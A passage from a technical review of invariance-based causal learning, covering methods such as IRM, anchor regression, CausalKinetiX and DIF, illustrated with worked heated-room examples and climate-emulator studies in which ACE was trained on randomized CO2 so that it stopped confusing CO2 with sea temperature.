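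More recent studies suggest that the choice of environments explains part of this. In *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026) applied IRMv1 to text classification with shortcuts of known origin. In most of their setups, the shortcut agreed with the correct label 70% of the time in one training environment and 90% in the other, and always pointed to a wrong label in the test data. They used three datasets and produced the shortcut in three ways: the label generated it, a hidden variable influenced both the shortcut and the label, or the sampling favored examples in which the two agreed. IRMv1 beat plain training on the test data in all nine combinations, by 6.9 to 58.1 percentage points, but was 2.2 to 11.7 points less accurate on data like the training data.

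These conditions favored IRMv1 because the researchers trained only a linear layer on top of a frozen language model, which is close to the case the theory covers, and designed the environments to expose the shortcut. They also describe earlier work on deciding whether one sentence follows from another, where using text genres as environments helped little, but environments built to differ in a known bias worked better. Dividing plant records by month or by site is like dividing text by genre, and it helps only if the misleading relationship happens to vary between the parts.

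Behnam and Wang (2026), in *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning*, offer another explanation for the poor benchmark results, which is that a method may enforce the wrong kind of invariance. They distinguish three kinds:

- the outcome is independent of the environment once we know the representation, which is close to IRM's condition;
- the representation is independent of the environment once we know the outcome, which suits cases where the outcome causes the inputs, as a disease causes symptoms;
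- the representation has the same distribution in every environment.

In the worked example with s = 1 and s = 4, the second condition would keep X₂, because X₂ is always Y plus unit noise, and discard X₁. The third would discard both variables in their current form because their variances change. During training, Behnam and Wang's method measures how badly a representation violates each condition and shifts weight towards the one it can satisfy while still predicting well. The method achieved state-of-the-art accuracy on three of the DomainBed datasets, so plain training is no longer the best method on those three. But these datasets only test classification, and a model that classifies new photographs accurately may still predict the effect of an action incorrectly.

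Some researchers now include invariance penalties in models meant to predict such effects. Kim, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic, Debiased, and Invariant Counterfactual Generation under General Interventions*, add one to the loss of a generator that produces outcomes under alternative interventions, and they apply the method to world models. Their guarantee depends on the same premise as the older methods, that some representation of the inputs and the intervention has a stable relationship with the outcome.

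### The cost of an exact search

Invariant causal prediction avoids some of these failures by testing every subset of inputs, but the number of subsets doubles with each added input. Twenty inputs have about a million subsets, and fifty have about 10¹⁵. Gu and colleagues proved that no algorithm can avoid this growth in general unless P = NP, which most computer scientists think is false.

The basic task is to decide whether, given the exact covariances of the inputs and the outcome in two environments, any subset of inputs has regression coefficients that are the same in both and not all zero. Any instance of 3SAT, a standard hard problem about satisfying a list of logical conditions, can be translated into this task, so a fast method for finding invariant subsets would also solve 3SAT quickly. The task remains hard even when the environments differ enough to determine the answer uniquely.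 The result also rules out fast approximate methods that guarantee reasonably small prediction errors in the worst case. Sparse regression is easier in this respect, because fast approximations to it usually predict well.

The theorem concerns the hardest cases and a method that starts with no causal knowledge. An engineer who can rule out most inputs on physical grounds has far fewer subsets to test. Gu and colleagues also propose a cheaper estimator that minimizes

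average risk + γ Σⱼ wⱼ|βⱼ|

where βⱼ is the coefficient of input j. The weight wⱼ is large if including that input makes the regression vary between environments. A second setting limits how much computation goes into the weights. If the inputs depend on one another in a simple enough way, a small budget is sufficient to recover the causal coefficients.

### What two auxiliary environments can determine

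Under stronger assumptions, the number of environments need not grow with the number of variables. In *Causal learning with the invariance principle*, Montagna and Locatello (2026) prove that one base environment and two auxiliary ones are enough to identify the entire causal graph, even with arbitrary nonlinear mechanisms. An earlier result in *On the Identifiability of Causal Graphs with the Invariance Principle* (2025) required Gaussian noise.

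The proof is easiest to follow for two variables, where X₁ causes X₂ through X₂ = f(X₁, S₂) and S₂ is the noise. The probability density of the data at a point consists of the density of the noise values that produced it and a factor for how much f stretches or squeezes the space around them. The mechanism determines this factor, so it is the same in every environment. When we subtract the log densities of two environments, it cancels. Differentiating the result with respect to x₂ gives

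(∂s₂/∂x₂) · gₑ(s₂)

where gₑ depends only on how the distribution of S₂ differs between the base environment and auxiliary environment e. The term ∂s₂/∂x₂ again belongs to the mechanism, so it cancels when we divide the expression for one auxiliary environment by the expression for the other. This last step is why the method needs two of them. The ratio that remains depends only on S₂ and is therefore independent of X₁. The corresponding ratio for X₁ mixes both noises and is generally not independent of X₂. In a larger system, a variable whose ratio is independent of all the others has no effects among them. We can remove it and repeat the test on the rest until we have the full causal order.

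Once the order is known, the mechanisms can be determined up to a relabeling of the noise values. Montagna and Locatello conclude that three environments are enough even for counterfactual questions. Their tests used artificial data from graphs of 3 to 20 variables, with 3,000 observations per environment. About 10% of the arrows contradicted the estimated order in graphs of three variables, and about 30% did in graphs of twenty. Four established methods that don't compare environments did no better than a random order.

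Montagna and Locatello observe the causal variables directly, whereas IRM has to construct them from raw inputs, so their theorem does not resolve the earlier objections to IRM. It is also compatible with the hardness theorem, because it requires every noise term to change its distribution, while the hardness theorem covers every possible pair of covariance matrices, including those from environments that leave many variables undisturbed. Montagna and Locatello also require a graph without loops, no hidden common causes, and noise values that can be calculated from the observed variables.

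A heated building violates several of these conditions. Its thermostats create loops, unrecorded sunshine warms several rooms at once, and two winters may differ in the weather but not in the sensor errors. Montagna and Locatello show that one can tell from the data when some noise terms have not changed, but they leave open which parts of the graph are still identifiable in that case. They tested only on artificial data and present their algorithm mainly as a check on the theory.

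### When a non-causal predictor is better

Relying on X₂ can improve predictions, although everything so far has treated it as an error. In the worked example, the pooled regression had risks of 0.59 and 0.84, against 1 and 4 for the causal predictor. If X₂ becomes noisier, the pooled regression still predicts better in the first environment until the variance of that noise rises from 1 to 1.8, and in the second until it reaches 7.2. Gu and colleagues make the same point with a classifier for cows and camels. Suppose the background matches the animal, grass for cows and sand for camels, in 95% of pictures from one source and 70% from another. An invariant classifier ignores the background because its reliability varies, but the background is still useful in any new collection where it matches the animal in more than 50% of pictures.

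Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues (2018), in *Anchor regression*, turn the expected size of the shift into a setting. An anchor A is a variable that comes from outside the system and causes differences in the data, such as the site, the season or a setpoint. Let r = Y − bX be the prediction error and r_A the part of it that a linear regression on the anchor can predict. Anchor regression chooses the coefficients b that minimize

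E[(r − r_A)²] + γ E[r_A²]

When γ = 1, anchor regression is the same as ordinary regression. A larger γ increases the penalty on errors that vary with the anchor, and as γ grows without limit, the estimate approaches the instrumental-variable estimate. The theory assumes a linear system but allows hidden common causes and feedback loops.

The room with the proportional thermostat shows what γ does. When its setpoint and the weather vary independently and by the same amount, ordinary regression of temperature on valve position gives a slope of 10 instead of the true 30. With the setpoint as anchor, the slope becomes

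(30γ − 10)/(γ + 1)

The minimizing slope is 10 for γ = 1, 20 for γ = 3 and 26 for γ = 9, and it approaches 30 as γ grows. For each γ, the quantity being minimized equals the average squared error in a winter when the setpoint's variance is γ times its variance in the training data. A slope of 20 is therefore best for forecasting a winter with three times the variance, even though the true slope is 30. If conditions don't change, the true slope doubles the average squared error compared with a slope of 10. It becomes the better of the two only once the variance has more than tripled.

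Rothenhäusler and colleagues also allow anchors that would not be valid instruments, such as a setpoint that tenants raise whenever they draw the curtains. Anchor regression no longer recovers the true effect with such anchors, but it still protects forecasts against larger shifts of the same kind.

These advantages apply only to forecasts made while the system's own mechanisms set the inputs. If a tenant moves the valve by hand, a slope of 10 or 20 gives the wrong answer, however small the change. Likewise, the pooled regression implies that raising X₂ by one unit raises Y by 0.71, although X₂ has no effect on Y. Krueger and colleagues make the same distinction, holding that invariant prediction can sometimes use non-causal relationships but that choosing an intervention requires a causal model.

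## Can invariance be used to learn how a system changes over time?

Most of the invariance methods described so far look for a fixed relationship between inputs and an outcome. A heated room has no such relationship while its temperature is still changing. Suppose it is 5 °C outside and the valve is half open. A room that starts at 20 °C stays there, while a room that starts at 10 °C warms at 3.3 degrees an hour. The weather and the valve are the same, but the temperatures differ. What the two rooms share is the heat equation, which sets the rate of change. Chemists call such a rule a rate law. With time in hours, it reads

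dT/dt = (O − T)/3 + 10v

Looking for an invariant rate law brings new difficulties. Instruments rarely measure a rate directly, and estimating it from successive readings magnifies measurement errors. If a thermometer can be off by 0.1 degrees and we read it every six minutes, the estimated rate can be off by 2 degrees an hour. Successive readings also depend on one another, so a hundred readings from one warm-up are not a hundred independent tests of an equation. Finally, the equations for different environments can differ in their terms as well as their coefficients. An open window doubles the coefficient of heat loss, but a fan heater adds a new term.

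### Leaving out one experiment at a time

Pfister, Bauer and Peters (2019), in *Learning stable and predictive structures in kinetic systems*, developed CausalKinetiX, a method for finding the rate law of a single target variable Y. As in invariant causal prediction, they assume that some set of variables determines the target in the same way in every experiment, here by determining its rate of change, dY/dt. The other variables can behave in any way and need no equations of their own.

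The method scores each candidate equation in four steps:

1. Draw a smooth curve through the target's readings in one experiment, ignoring the candidate.
2. Fit the candidate's coefficients to all the other experiments.
3. Use the fitted equation and the measured inputs to calculate the target's rate of change at each reading in the left-out experiment.
4. Draw a second smooth curve that must have those rates, and compare how far the two curves miss the readings.

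The score is the average of (B − A)/A over all runs, where A and B are the mean squared errors of the first and second curves. An equation scores well only if it fits the data and the same coefficients work across experiments.

We can try this on two candidates for a room with a proportional thermostat, a setpoint of 20 °C and an outdoor temperature of 0 °C:

dT/dt = −θ₁T + θ₂v

dT/dt = −θ₁T + θ₂S

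If the thermostat's gain is 0.1 in the experiments used for fitting, both equations fit perfectly, the first with coefficients 1/3 and 10, the second with 4/3 and 1. In the left-out experiment, the gain is 0.2 and the room starts at 16 °C. The thermostat opens the valve to 0.8, and the room warms at 2.7 degrees an hour. The first equation gives this rate. The second gives cooling at 1.3 degrees an hour, because its coefficients depend on the old gain. Over the next hour, the second equation's curve has to fall by 2.3 degrees, while the room warms by 1 degree. If every experiment had used the same thermostat, both equations would have fit the left-out experiment too.

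Pfister and colleagues rank variables by how many of the best-scoring equations use each one. They prove that with ever more repetitions and finer time resolution, every invariant equation will rank above every non-invariant one. In large systems they first discard terms that predict poorly, because there are too many combinations to test. This step could discard a real cause that had little influence in the training experiments.

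### Simulated reactions and a metabolic network

Pfister and colleagues tested CausalKinetiX on a simulation of 11 substances in the Maillard reaction, which browns food. Each dataset contained one undisturbed experiment and four in which they changed starting concentrations and blocked some reactions that did not involve the target. In more than half of 500 simulations, CausalKinetiX ranked all the true causes above every other variable, and it did better than the competing methods. A version that did not leave out experiments lost accuracy faster as the candidate equations grew longer.

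The researchers also used real measurements of 411 metabolites at 11 time points under five conditions. A ten-term equation chosen only for its fit had a lower error than CausalKinetiX on the data used for fitting (0.83 against 0.96). The researchers then refitted the coefficients without one condition and predicted the target under that condition. The average error was 1.41 for CausalKinetiX, 2.95 for the ten-term equation and 3.45 for a three-term equation chosen for its fit. They had used all five conditions to choose the form of the equations, so the left-out condition was not entirely new. However, CausalKinetiX also did best in a harder test that left the condition out of both choosing the form and fitting the coefficients.

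The true causes were known in the simulations, so those results show that the method can find causes. Nobody knows the true causes in the metabolic network, so that result concerns only prediction. Those predictions also relied on measurements of the other metabolites under the new condition. In the room example, an equation of this kind could predict the temperature after a tenant fixes the valve in place, but not how a thermostat would move the valve.

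CausalKinetiX can misidentify causes when some are unrecorded. In another simulation, the target had two direct causes, one of them unrecorded, and a third variable closely tracked the unrecorded one. The method identified the third variable as a cause. When the experiments disturbed that variable more strongly, the equation based on it was no longer stable, and the method usually ranked the recorded cause first.

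### A shared model with a small context

CausalKinetiX assumes that the target's own rate law never changes, which is false if someone opens a window. Two other methods, LEADS (2021) and CoDA (2022), allow part of the law to differ between environments. Liu, He and colleagues (2025), in *Environment Inference for Learning Generalizable Dynamical System*, describe them as

LEADS: dx/dt = f(x) + gₑ(x)

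CoDA: dx/dt = f(x; θ + φₑ)

LEADS adds a separate correction gₑ for each environment e to a shared function f. CoDA uses one network with shared weights θ and shifts them by φₑ, which depends on a context of only a few numbers. Both penalize the environment-specific part, because otherwise the corrections could fit the data by themselves and the shared part could learn nothing.

The shared part that LEADS learns need not be a real mechanism. Suppose a room loses heat at a rate of 1/3 per hour with the window shut and 2/3 with it open. The squared corrections are smallest when the shared rate is 1/2, with corrections of −1/6 for the shut window and +1/6 for the open one. The room doesn't lose heat at the shared rate in either state.

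To use either method in a new environment, engineers freeze the shared part and fit the specific part to new trajectories. Liu and colleagues used four to ten trajectories per environment. This can give good forecasts, but the new data must be collected after the change. For example, the misleading equation with the setpoint fits both thermostats perfectly if each environment may have its own coefficients. When a tenant then fixes the valve at 0.8, the room warms towards 24 °C, but the equation, with the second thermostat's coefficients, predicts 17.1 °C. Refitting the coefficients to a few hours of new records would make the equation fit perfectly again, but the tenant wanted a prediction before changing the valve.

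### Extracting the terms that all environments share

Gui, Li and Ji (2025), in *Discovering Physics Laws of Dynamical Systems via Invariant Function Learning*, try to isolate the common part of the law. Their simulated pendulums all obey

dω/dt = −α² sin θ + an extra term

where θ is the angle and ω its rate of change. Depending on the environment, the extra term represents one of two kinds of friction, a spring or a motor. The goal is to recover −α² sin θ, although no pendulum in the training data moves by that term alone.

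DIF takes the first third of a pendulum's trajectory and produces two descriptions, one for the part of the law of motion shared across environments and one for the rest. A decoder turns the sum of the two into a network for the full motion, and the first alone into a network for the shared part. Both networks are trained to match the observed rates of change. At the same time, another network is trained to predict the environment from the shared description, and that description is adjusted to make the prediction fail. The shared part should therefore explain as much of the motion as possible without revealing the environment.

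IRM and V-REx don't suit this task because they favor predictors that work well in every environment, and the frictionless law predicts the motion of a damped pendulum badly. DIF's shared part had an error of 0.80 on the actual trajectories, where 0 is perfect and 1 is about as bad as always predicting the average. Its full model had an error of 0.17.

Gui and colleagues scored the shared part against simulations of the same pendulums without the extra term. The best DIF model had an error of 0.36, compared with 0.70 for IRM, 0.73 for V-REx and 0.97 for the shared part of an adapted CoDA. A formula fitted to DIF's output was −0.97α² sin θ, very close to the true one. DIF also did well on an epidemic model, with an error of 0.07 against 0.27 for the next best method, but it was only slightly ahead on a predator-prey model, at 0.62 against 0.68. CoDA was at a disadvantage because this task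 doesn't allow the fine-tuning it was designed for.

This test involves an intervention, since removing friction changes the pendulum's equation and the simulator provides the true result. But the test pendulums came from the same four kinds of environment as the training data. DIF also cannot distinguish a law of nature from something all the environments happen to share. If every training pendulum had swung in air, DIF would have included air resistance in the law.

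### Environments without labels

LEADS and CoDA require each trajectory to be labeled with its environment, but records often lack these labels. Liu and colleagues infer them with DynaInfer, a method similar to k-means clustering. It starts with several untrained models, assigns each trajectory to the model that predicts it best, retrains the models on their assigned trajectories, and repeats. Liu and colleagues prove that the training loss never rises between rounds, though the procedure can still stop at a suboptimal solution.

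In simulations of predators and prey in nine environments, LEADS had a mean squared error of 0.074 when it treated all trajectories as coming from one environment. With DynaInfer's environment labels, the error was 0.00008, almost the same as the 0.00007 with the true labels. Performance was usually best when the assumed number of environments was correct, and assuming too many did little harm.

Sorting trajectories by how well a model fits them can also hide a wrong equation. The equation with the setpoint proved wrong when it failed to carry over from one thermostat to the other. But if DynaInfer sorted the room's records by thermostat, that equation would fit every group perfectly.

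The four methods differ in what they can predict in a new regime and in the data they need from it:

| Method | What it predicts | Data needed from the new regime |
|---|---|---|
| CausalKinetiX | The target's path, if its rate law is unchanged | Measurements of the law's inputs and the target's starting value |
| LEADS or CoDA | The full motion | Several trajectories |
| DIF | The motion under the shared terms alone | The first third or half of a trajectory |
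| DynaInfer with LEADS or CoDA | The full motion | Several trajectories, or the first moments of one if the regime occurred in training |

### Process monitoring and soft sensors

Industrial engineers hope that causal models will keep working when a plant's operating conditions change. *Graph Autoencoder Process Monitoring* (Zhang, 2026) applies this idea to fault detection. An autoencoder is a network that compresses data and then reconstructs them. If it has learned only from normal operation, a poor reconstruction suggests a fault. Zhang's version first estimates how strongly the plant's variables are connected in each short time window. It then learns one fixed graph that stays close to these changing connections and agrees with a graph drawn from process knowledge, and uses that fixed graph to reconstruct the data.

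On the simulated Tennessee Eastman plant, this model flagged 82% of readings taken during faults, compared with 70% for a similar model whose graph kept changing. But it also raised false alarms on 5.9% of normal readings, compared with 1.2% for the other model, so part of the gain may come from a more sensitive alarm.

The evidence that the graph is causal is weak. The term meant to enforce invariance adds up the absolute differences between the fixed graph and the changing ones. Taken alone, it is smallest when each connection in the fixed graph has the median of its strengths across windows. A connection with strength 0.9 in 60% of windows and 0.1 in the rest would therefore get 0.9, the same as one that stayed at 0.9 throughout. Zhang acknowledges that the approach needs data with enough variation, but trained the model on 960 readings from normal operation and used process knowledge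 to make up for the missing variation. The learned graph agrees with the process graph, but this is expected because training rewards that agreement. The Tennessee Eastman tests introduced faults rather than new operating modes, and none covered what would happen if an operator moved a valve.

A soft sensor estimates a quantity that is hard to measure, such as product quality, from readings that are easy to get. *Causal Feature Selection Framework for Stable Soft Sensor Modeling* (Chen, Li and Zio, 2026) chooses the sensor's inputs with a technique called cross mapping. If the weather affects a room's temperature, the temperature record contains traces of the weather, so we can partly reconstruct the weather from it. Therefore, if Y can be reconstructed from the history of X, cross mapping treats this as evidence that Y affects X. Chen and colleagues repeat the test for different time delays,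 and a second version tries to remove effects that pass through other variables.

In two industrial case studies, the first version reduced the average error by about 8.9% compared with the best existing selection method. The second version, which looks for direct causes, reduced the error in the worst scenario by a further 7.7%. The researchers also set the threshold for accepting an input to minimize validation error. These are gains in prediction, which a soft sensor can achieve without causal inputs. For example, a thermostat's valve position can indicate the weather without affecting it.

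### States that no experiment reached

Liu and colleagues, citing work by Göring and colleagues (2024) on out-of-domain reconstruction of dynamical systems, warn that most generalization methods fail without prior knowledge of the new domain. One reason is that experiments may never cover some of the system's possible states. In those states, a learned law can diverge from the true one, as it does for the pendulum. When Gui and colleagues fitted formulas to the IRM and V-REx models, the pull in both depended on θ instead of sin θ. For small swings, θ and sin θ are almost equal. But when the pendulum points straight up, the true pull is zero, while a pull proportional to θ is twice as strong as when the pendulum is horizontal.

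Systems that can settle in more than one place are harder still. Take the equation

dx/dt = x − x³

If x starts above zero, it approaches 1, and if it starts below zero, it approaches −1. A second law could be identical above zero but have dx/dt = −x below it, so that x approaches zero instead. Both laws fit every trajectory that starts above zero, just as many linear models can agree on the visible subspace and differ outside it. Adding environments doesn't help if all their trajectories also start above zero. To choose between the two laws, we need either an experiment that starts below zero or some knowledge of the equation's form.

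## What changes when the training data contain interventions?

If past records lack the combinations of conditions that would reveal a cause, a simulator can often supply them, because its users can set each input separately, even to values that never occur together in reality. The Allen Institute for AI's climate emulator, ACE, is a good test of what such runs add, because its developers trained closely matched versions with and without them.

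### An emulator that relied on the wrong input

ACE is a neural network that predicts the state of the global atmosphere six hours ahead, then repeats the step from its own prediction. *ACE2* (Watt-Meyer, Henn and colleagues, 2024) describes a version that simulates about 1,500 years per day of computing. ACE2 does not predict the ocean, so users supply the sea surface temperature, along with the CO2 concentration. Given these inputs, it accurately reproduced the global temperature trends of the past 80 years.

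That success doesn't show which input produced the trend, because the sea warmed while CO2 rose. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the air warms by 1 degree for each degree of sea warming and by another 0.2 degrees for each doubling of CO2. If every doubling in the records came with 4 degrees of sea warming, then all models of the form

ΔT = βΔS + (4.2 − 4β)D

fit perfectly, where ΔT is the warming of the air, ΔS that of the sea, and D the number of doublings. The true value of β is 1. A model with β = 0.2 attributes most of the trend to CO2. If the sea warms by 4 degrees and CO2 stays the same, it predicts 0.8 degrees of warming instead of 4. If β is negative, it predicts cooling.

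*Disentangling the effects of sea surface temperature and CO2* (Clark, Arcomano and colleagues, 2026) examines two versions of ACE with this problem. Both imitate SHiELD, a physics-based atmosphere model from the US weather and ocean agency NOAA. ACE2-SHiELD was trained on simulations of 1940 to 2020 with the observed sea temperatures and CO2. ACE2-SOM was trained on simulations of settled climates at one, two and four times the recent CO2 concentration, in which SHiELD exchanged heat with a "slab ocean", a simple layer of water without currents.

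In one test with CO2 fixed at its 1979 level and sea temperatures set to observed values, ACE2-SHiELD warmed by only about 0.3 K between 1980 and 2020. This is too little, because most of the warming reaches the air through the sea. Yermakov, Arcomano and colleagues (2026), in *Variable Masking for Climate Emulation in ACE*, point out that physics-based models reproduce the historical warming from observed sea temperatures even with CO2 at its preindustrial level.

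A second test made the sea 4 K warmer everywhere and left CO2 at historical levels. ACE2-SHiELD warmed the air over the ocean only slightly and cooled the land. A third test abruptly quadrupled CO2. A real ocean or a slab ocean model takes years to warm up, which slows the warming of the atmosphere. In ACE2-SOM's training data, high CO2 had always come with a warm sea. Its lower atmosphere reached the fully adjusted climate for quadrupled CO2 in about 90 days, although no source supplied the energy for this.

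### Drawing CO2 at random

Clark and colleagues' remedy was to run SHiELD with sea temperatures and CO2 that varied independently. They made nine simulations of five years each. In all nine, the sea followed its usual seasonal cycle plus a uniform warming that grew by 1 K per year. Every 30 days, each simulation received a new CO2 concentration

X = 2ⁿX₀

with n drawn at random between −2 and 2. The central value X₀ was the 1997 concentration of 363 parts per million in three runs, twice that in another three, and four times that in the rest. CO2 therefore ranged from a quarter of the 1997 level to 16 times that level, and a warm sea occurred with low CO2 as well as high.

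The new emulator, ACE2S-SHiELD+, trained on 90 simulated years: 30 from historical simulations, 30 from settled climates and 30 from the random-CO2 runs. ACE2-SHiELD trained on about 132 years and ACE2-SOM on 120. Sea temperature and CO2 still rise together in two thirds of the new training data, but a model that attributes the effect of sea temperature to CO2 makes large errors in the remaining third.

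The researchers also added an energy constraint. After each six-hour step, the constraint compares the change in the atmosphere's total energy with the energy the model predicted would enter and leave. It then shifts the temperature by the same amount everywhere to remove the difference. To separate the effects of the constraint from those of the random-CO2 data, the researchers trained four configurations, each from two random starting points. Configurations without random-CO2 data received extra historical and settled-climate data, so that all four used 90 years of data.

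| Random-CO2 data | Energy constraint | Sea 4 K warmer | CO2 suddenly quadrupled |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Inaccurate | Responds too fast |
| No | Yes | Inaccurate | Slower, but still too fast |
| Yes | No | Accurate | Matches SHiELD |
| Yes | Yes | Accurate | Matches SHiELD |

When the sea was 4 K warmer, the full model's map of air temperature changes differed from SHiELD's by only 0.22 K (root mean square). The constraint had no clear effect in this test.

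For the quadrupling test, Clark and colleagues averaged 36 simulations, each 90 days long and started a month apart, to smooth out variations in the weather. The energy constraint alone did not produce the correct response times. It guarantees that the predicted energy flows add up, but those flows can still be wrong, and a uniform temperature shift may put the correction in the wrong place. When trained on random-CO2 data, the emulator approximately conserved energy even without the constraint.

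A constraint can also turn one error into another. After the quadrupling, ACE2-SOM's rainfall dropped by almost 1 mm a day, about ten times the drop in SHiELD. Some decrease is physically correct, but most of this one came from a rule that balances the moisture budget. The emulator's air gained water vapor far too quickly, without enough extra evaporation to supply it, so the rule reduced rainfall to make up the difference.

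The effect of training on random CO2 draws is clearest in the stratosphere. More CO2 cools the stratosphere, which covers about 63% of the distance to its new temperature in roughly a week. The full model reproduced this delay, but models trained without random-CO2 data jumped to the new temperature almost at once, because their training data contained no abrupt changes in CO2. The full model also reproduced the immediate decrease in sunlight reflected to space, which comes mainly from a loss of cloud, although ACE has no cloud variables. In a ten-year simulation after the quadrupling of CO2, the full model followed SHiELD to the new settled climate, while the constrained model without random-CO2 data had still not reached it by the end.

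The new data explain only part of the improvement. The versions without random-CO2 runs already did reasonably well near the surface when CO2 stayed at its 1979 level. Unlike ACE2-SHiELD, they were trained on both historical and settled climates and used a newer design that produces a range of possible forecasts instead of one. These versions still confused the two inputs, but the constant-CO2 test was too mild to show it.

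On ordinary tests, the full model did about as well as its predecessors, with somewhat larger temperature errors near sea ice. Clark and colleagues also ran the emulator for 1,000 years in each of four settled climates. Three runs remained stable, but in year 506 of the fourth, the north–south wind in the stratosphere fluctuated, and the water there dropped to almost nothing within a year. The air near the surface then warmed by 1.6 K over about eight years. ACE2-SOM had been stable in all four climates. The cause of the failure is unknown, but further tests suggest that neither the random-CO2 data nor the energy constraint was the main cause. An emulator can thus respond correctly to interventions for a decade and still drift into a false climate centuries later without any intervention.

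### Supplying the mechanism instead

Another way to get the effect of CO2 right is to calculate it from physics. In *Examining Fast Radiatively Driven Responses Using Machine-Learning Weather Emulators*, Mahesh, Collins and colleagues (2026) used a version of ACE trained only on simulations with greenhouse gases fixed at 2010 levels. At every step, a standard radiation code calculated how much a different CO2 concentration would heat or cool each layer of the atmosphere under a clear sky, and they added the result to ACE's temperatures. When CO2 is quadrupled, this adjustment is about 0.1 K a day in the lower atmosphere, much less than ordinary changes in the weather.

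The original ACE still gave the wrong rainfall response. Its network combines information from the whole globe to calculate the rain at each point, and its training data included no case where the entire globe warmed slightly at once. Mahesh and colleagues changed the network to calculate rain from the column of air above each point and its immediate neighbors. Trained on the same data, the modified emulator correctly predicted the size and direction of the change in global rainfall over the following weeks.

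This method needs no new climate simulations, but it works only for mechanisms that researchers can already calculate. Clark and colleagues note that it omits the effect of rapid cloud changes on radiation, and that nobody has tested it in long simulations in which the sea warms in response.

### Withholding CO2

One might stop a model from misusing an input by removing that input. The first phase of the AI Model Intercomparison Project (AIMIP) prohibited CO2 as an input because a model can infer the date from its steady rise, and so memorize when individual events such as major El Niños happened. *AIMIP Phase 1* (Henn, Bretherton and colleagues, 2026) compared eight models from six groups. The models learned from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physics-based model. They then simulated the atmosphere from 1979 to 2024, given the observed sea temperatures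 and sea ice.

Removing CO2 from the inputs also removed a real cause of warming. ACE2.1-ERA5, the version of ACE in the comparison, underestimated the warming trend, although a similar version with CO2 had captured it. Removing CO2 also did not guarantee correct responses to sea temperature. When Henn and colleagues made the sea 2 or 4 K warmer, ACE2.1-ERA5 and two other models predicted cooler land. Two more models predicted about equal warming over land and sea, without the extra warming over land that physics-based models predict. Only DLESyM, a learned model, and NeuralGCM-HRD, which combines learned parts with equations of motion, came fairly close to the physics-based model used for comparison.

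ACE2.1-ERA5 had no CO2 input, so confusion with CO2 cannot be the only reason why versions of ACE cool the land. Sea temperatures 4 K above the historical ones also lie far outside the training data, and network design seems to affect how a model extrapolates. These differences were hard to predict from the models' performance on past climate. Most had smaller average errors against ERA5 than the physics-based model, which was not fitted to ERA5.

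Yermakov and colleagues tried to improve the trend without restoring CO2. During training, they hid up to 20 of ACE's 43 inputs at random and indicated which ones were missing, but the network still had to predict every variable. This "masking" discourages the network from relying on any single input. They also tried subtracting the global average surface temperature from all temperature inputs and supplying that average as a separate number. The table gives the errors in yearly global air temperature for 2015 to 2024, years excluded from the training data.

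| | Ordinary temperatures | Global average separated |
|---|---|---|
| No masking | 0.30 K | 0.40 K |
| Masking | 0.51 K | 0.27 K |

Masking helped only in combination with the separated average. The combination also reduced the error in the warming trend from −0.28 to −0.18 K per decade, but the model still warmed too slowly, and its error in the total water in the air grew. Each number comes from a single training run, so chance may explain some of the differences. In coarser models trained five times each, masking alone made little difference, and the combination again performed best.

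Masking cannot replace random-CO2 runs because it hides parts of the historical record without adding new combinations of causes. In the invented example, a network trained with the sea temperature masked half the time learns to estimate it from CO2, but this does not train the network to predict what happens when the two no longer change together.

### Designing an interventional simulator

An interventional simulator produces training or test data with chosen variables set independently. Designing one starts with identifying the interventions users will ask about and the inputs that move together in existing records. *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* (Beucler, Neelin and colleagues, 2026) requires, at a minimum, that each influence on the climate enter a model as a separate input that users can vary by itself. A model can't reliably learn these separate effects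 from the historical record, because the record contains only one gradual warming, during which greenhouse gases, aerosols and other influences changed together.

Decoupling two variables may require cutting the mechanism that links them. In a simulator with a responsive ocean, higher CO2 eventually warms the sea and the correlation returns. Clark and colleagues prevented this by setting the sea temperature from outside. The equivalent for the heated room is to switch off the thermostat and set the valve at random while the simulated weather changes. This produces warm days with an open valve, which would never occur with a working thermostat.

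Some relationships don't need this treatment because natural conditions already vary enough. Beucler and colleagues give the example of snow. Today's climate includes so many combinations of temperature, humidity and precipitation, across latitudes and altitudes, that it plausibly covers the conditions under which snow will form and melt in a warmer world.

The interventions in the training data should cover a range somewhat wider than the intended use. Clark and colleagues trained on sea warming of up to 5 K for a test at 4 K. The scale on which values are drawn also matters. The heating effect of CO2 depends roughly on the logarithm of its concentration, so they drew the logarithm uniformly. If they had drawn the concentration uniformly between a quarter and four times the central value, 80% of the draws would have been above that value instead of half.

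How long to hold each setting depends on how fast the system responds. Thirty days is about four times the stratosphere's response time, long enough for it to nearly settle after each change. The room has a response time of three hours, so if the valve position changed every ten minutes, the temperature would move only about 5% of the way to its new resting point before the next change. A model could still learn the initial rate of warming from such data, but the data would rarely include the temperature at which the room settles. Holding every setting for days would supply few examples of the transition.

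Abrupt changes also expose timing errors. Earlier versions of ACE received the CO2 concentration from the start of each six-hour step, whereas SHiELD's energy flows depended on the concentration during the step. The mismatch hardly mattered while CO2 changed slowly, but Clark and colleagues had to realign the input for the random-CO2 data.

Simulating every combination of settings quickly requires too much computation, since five influences at three levels each give 243 combinations. Varying all five independently within the same runs avoids simulating each combination separately, but it provides little data on any particular one. Clark and colleagues leave open how to extend their design to aerosols, which are short-lived and differ greatly from place to place. They also added uniform sea warming, which does not separate the effects of different ocean regions.

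Womack, Bouabid and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal scenario design for climate emulation*, used an algorithm to design the emissions scenario for training a climate emulator. The emulator predicts temperature from emissions of three greenhouse gases, sulfur and black carbon, and its training data come from a simple, differentiable climate model. The algorithm trains the emulator on one scenario, measures its errors on a set of target scenarios, calculates how a small change in the training emissions would alter those errors, and adjusts the emissions accordingly. After many rounds, the training scenario may look nothing like a plausible future and can even include negative emissions.

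An emulator trained on one optimized scenario outperformed an emulator trained on six standard pathways. It also separated the effects of greenhouse gases and aerosols, although no training run had varied either alone. Some of the test scenarios had served as targets in the optimization, which favors the method, but Womack and colleagues kept several other sets out of the optimization. They also fed the optimized emissions into a more detailed climate model and trained a new emulator on the output. This emulator also outperformed one trained on the standard pathways, which suggests that a simulator that needs little compute can help design the runs of one that needs much more.

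### Matching the simulator under interventions

Random-CO2 training changes the data but scores the emulator's forecasts in the usual way. Dyer, Bishop and colleagues, in *Interventionally Consistent Surrogates for Complex Simulation Models*, a paper from the NeurIPS conference in 2024, make the interventions part of the training objective. Their surrogates imitate slow simulations of many interacting individuals. The objective is to minimize

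E_η[d(τ(P_ι), Q_ω(ι))]

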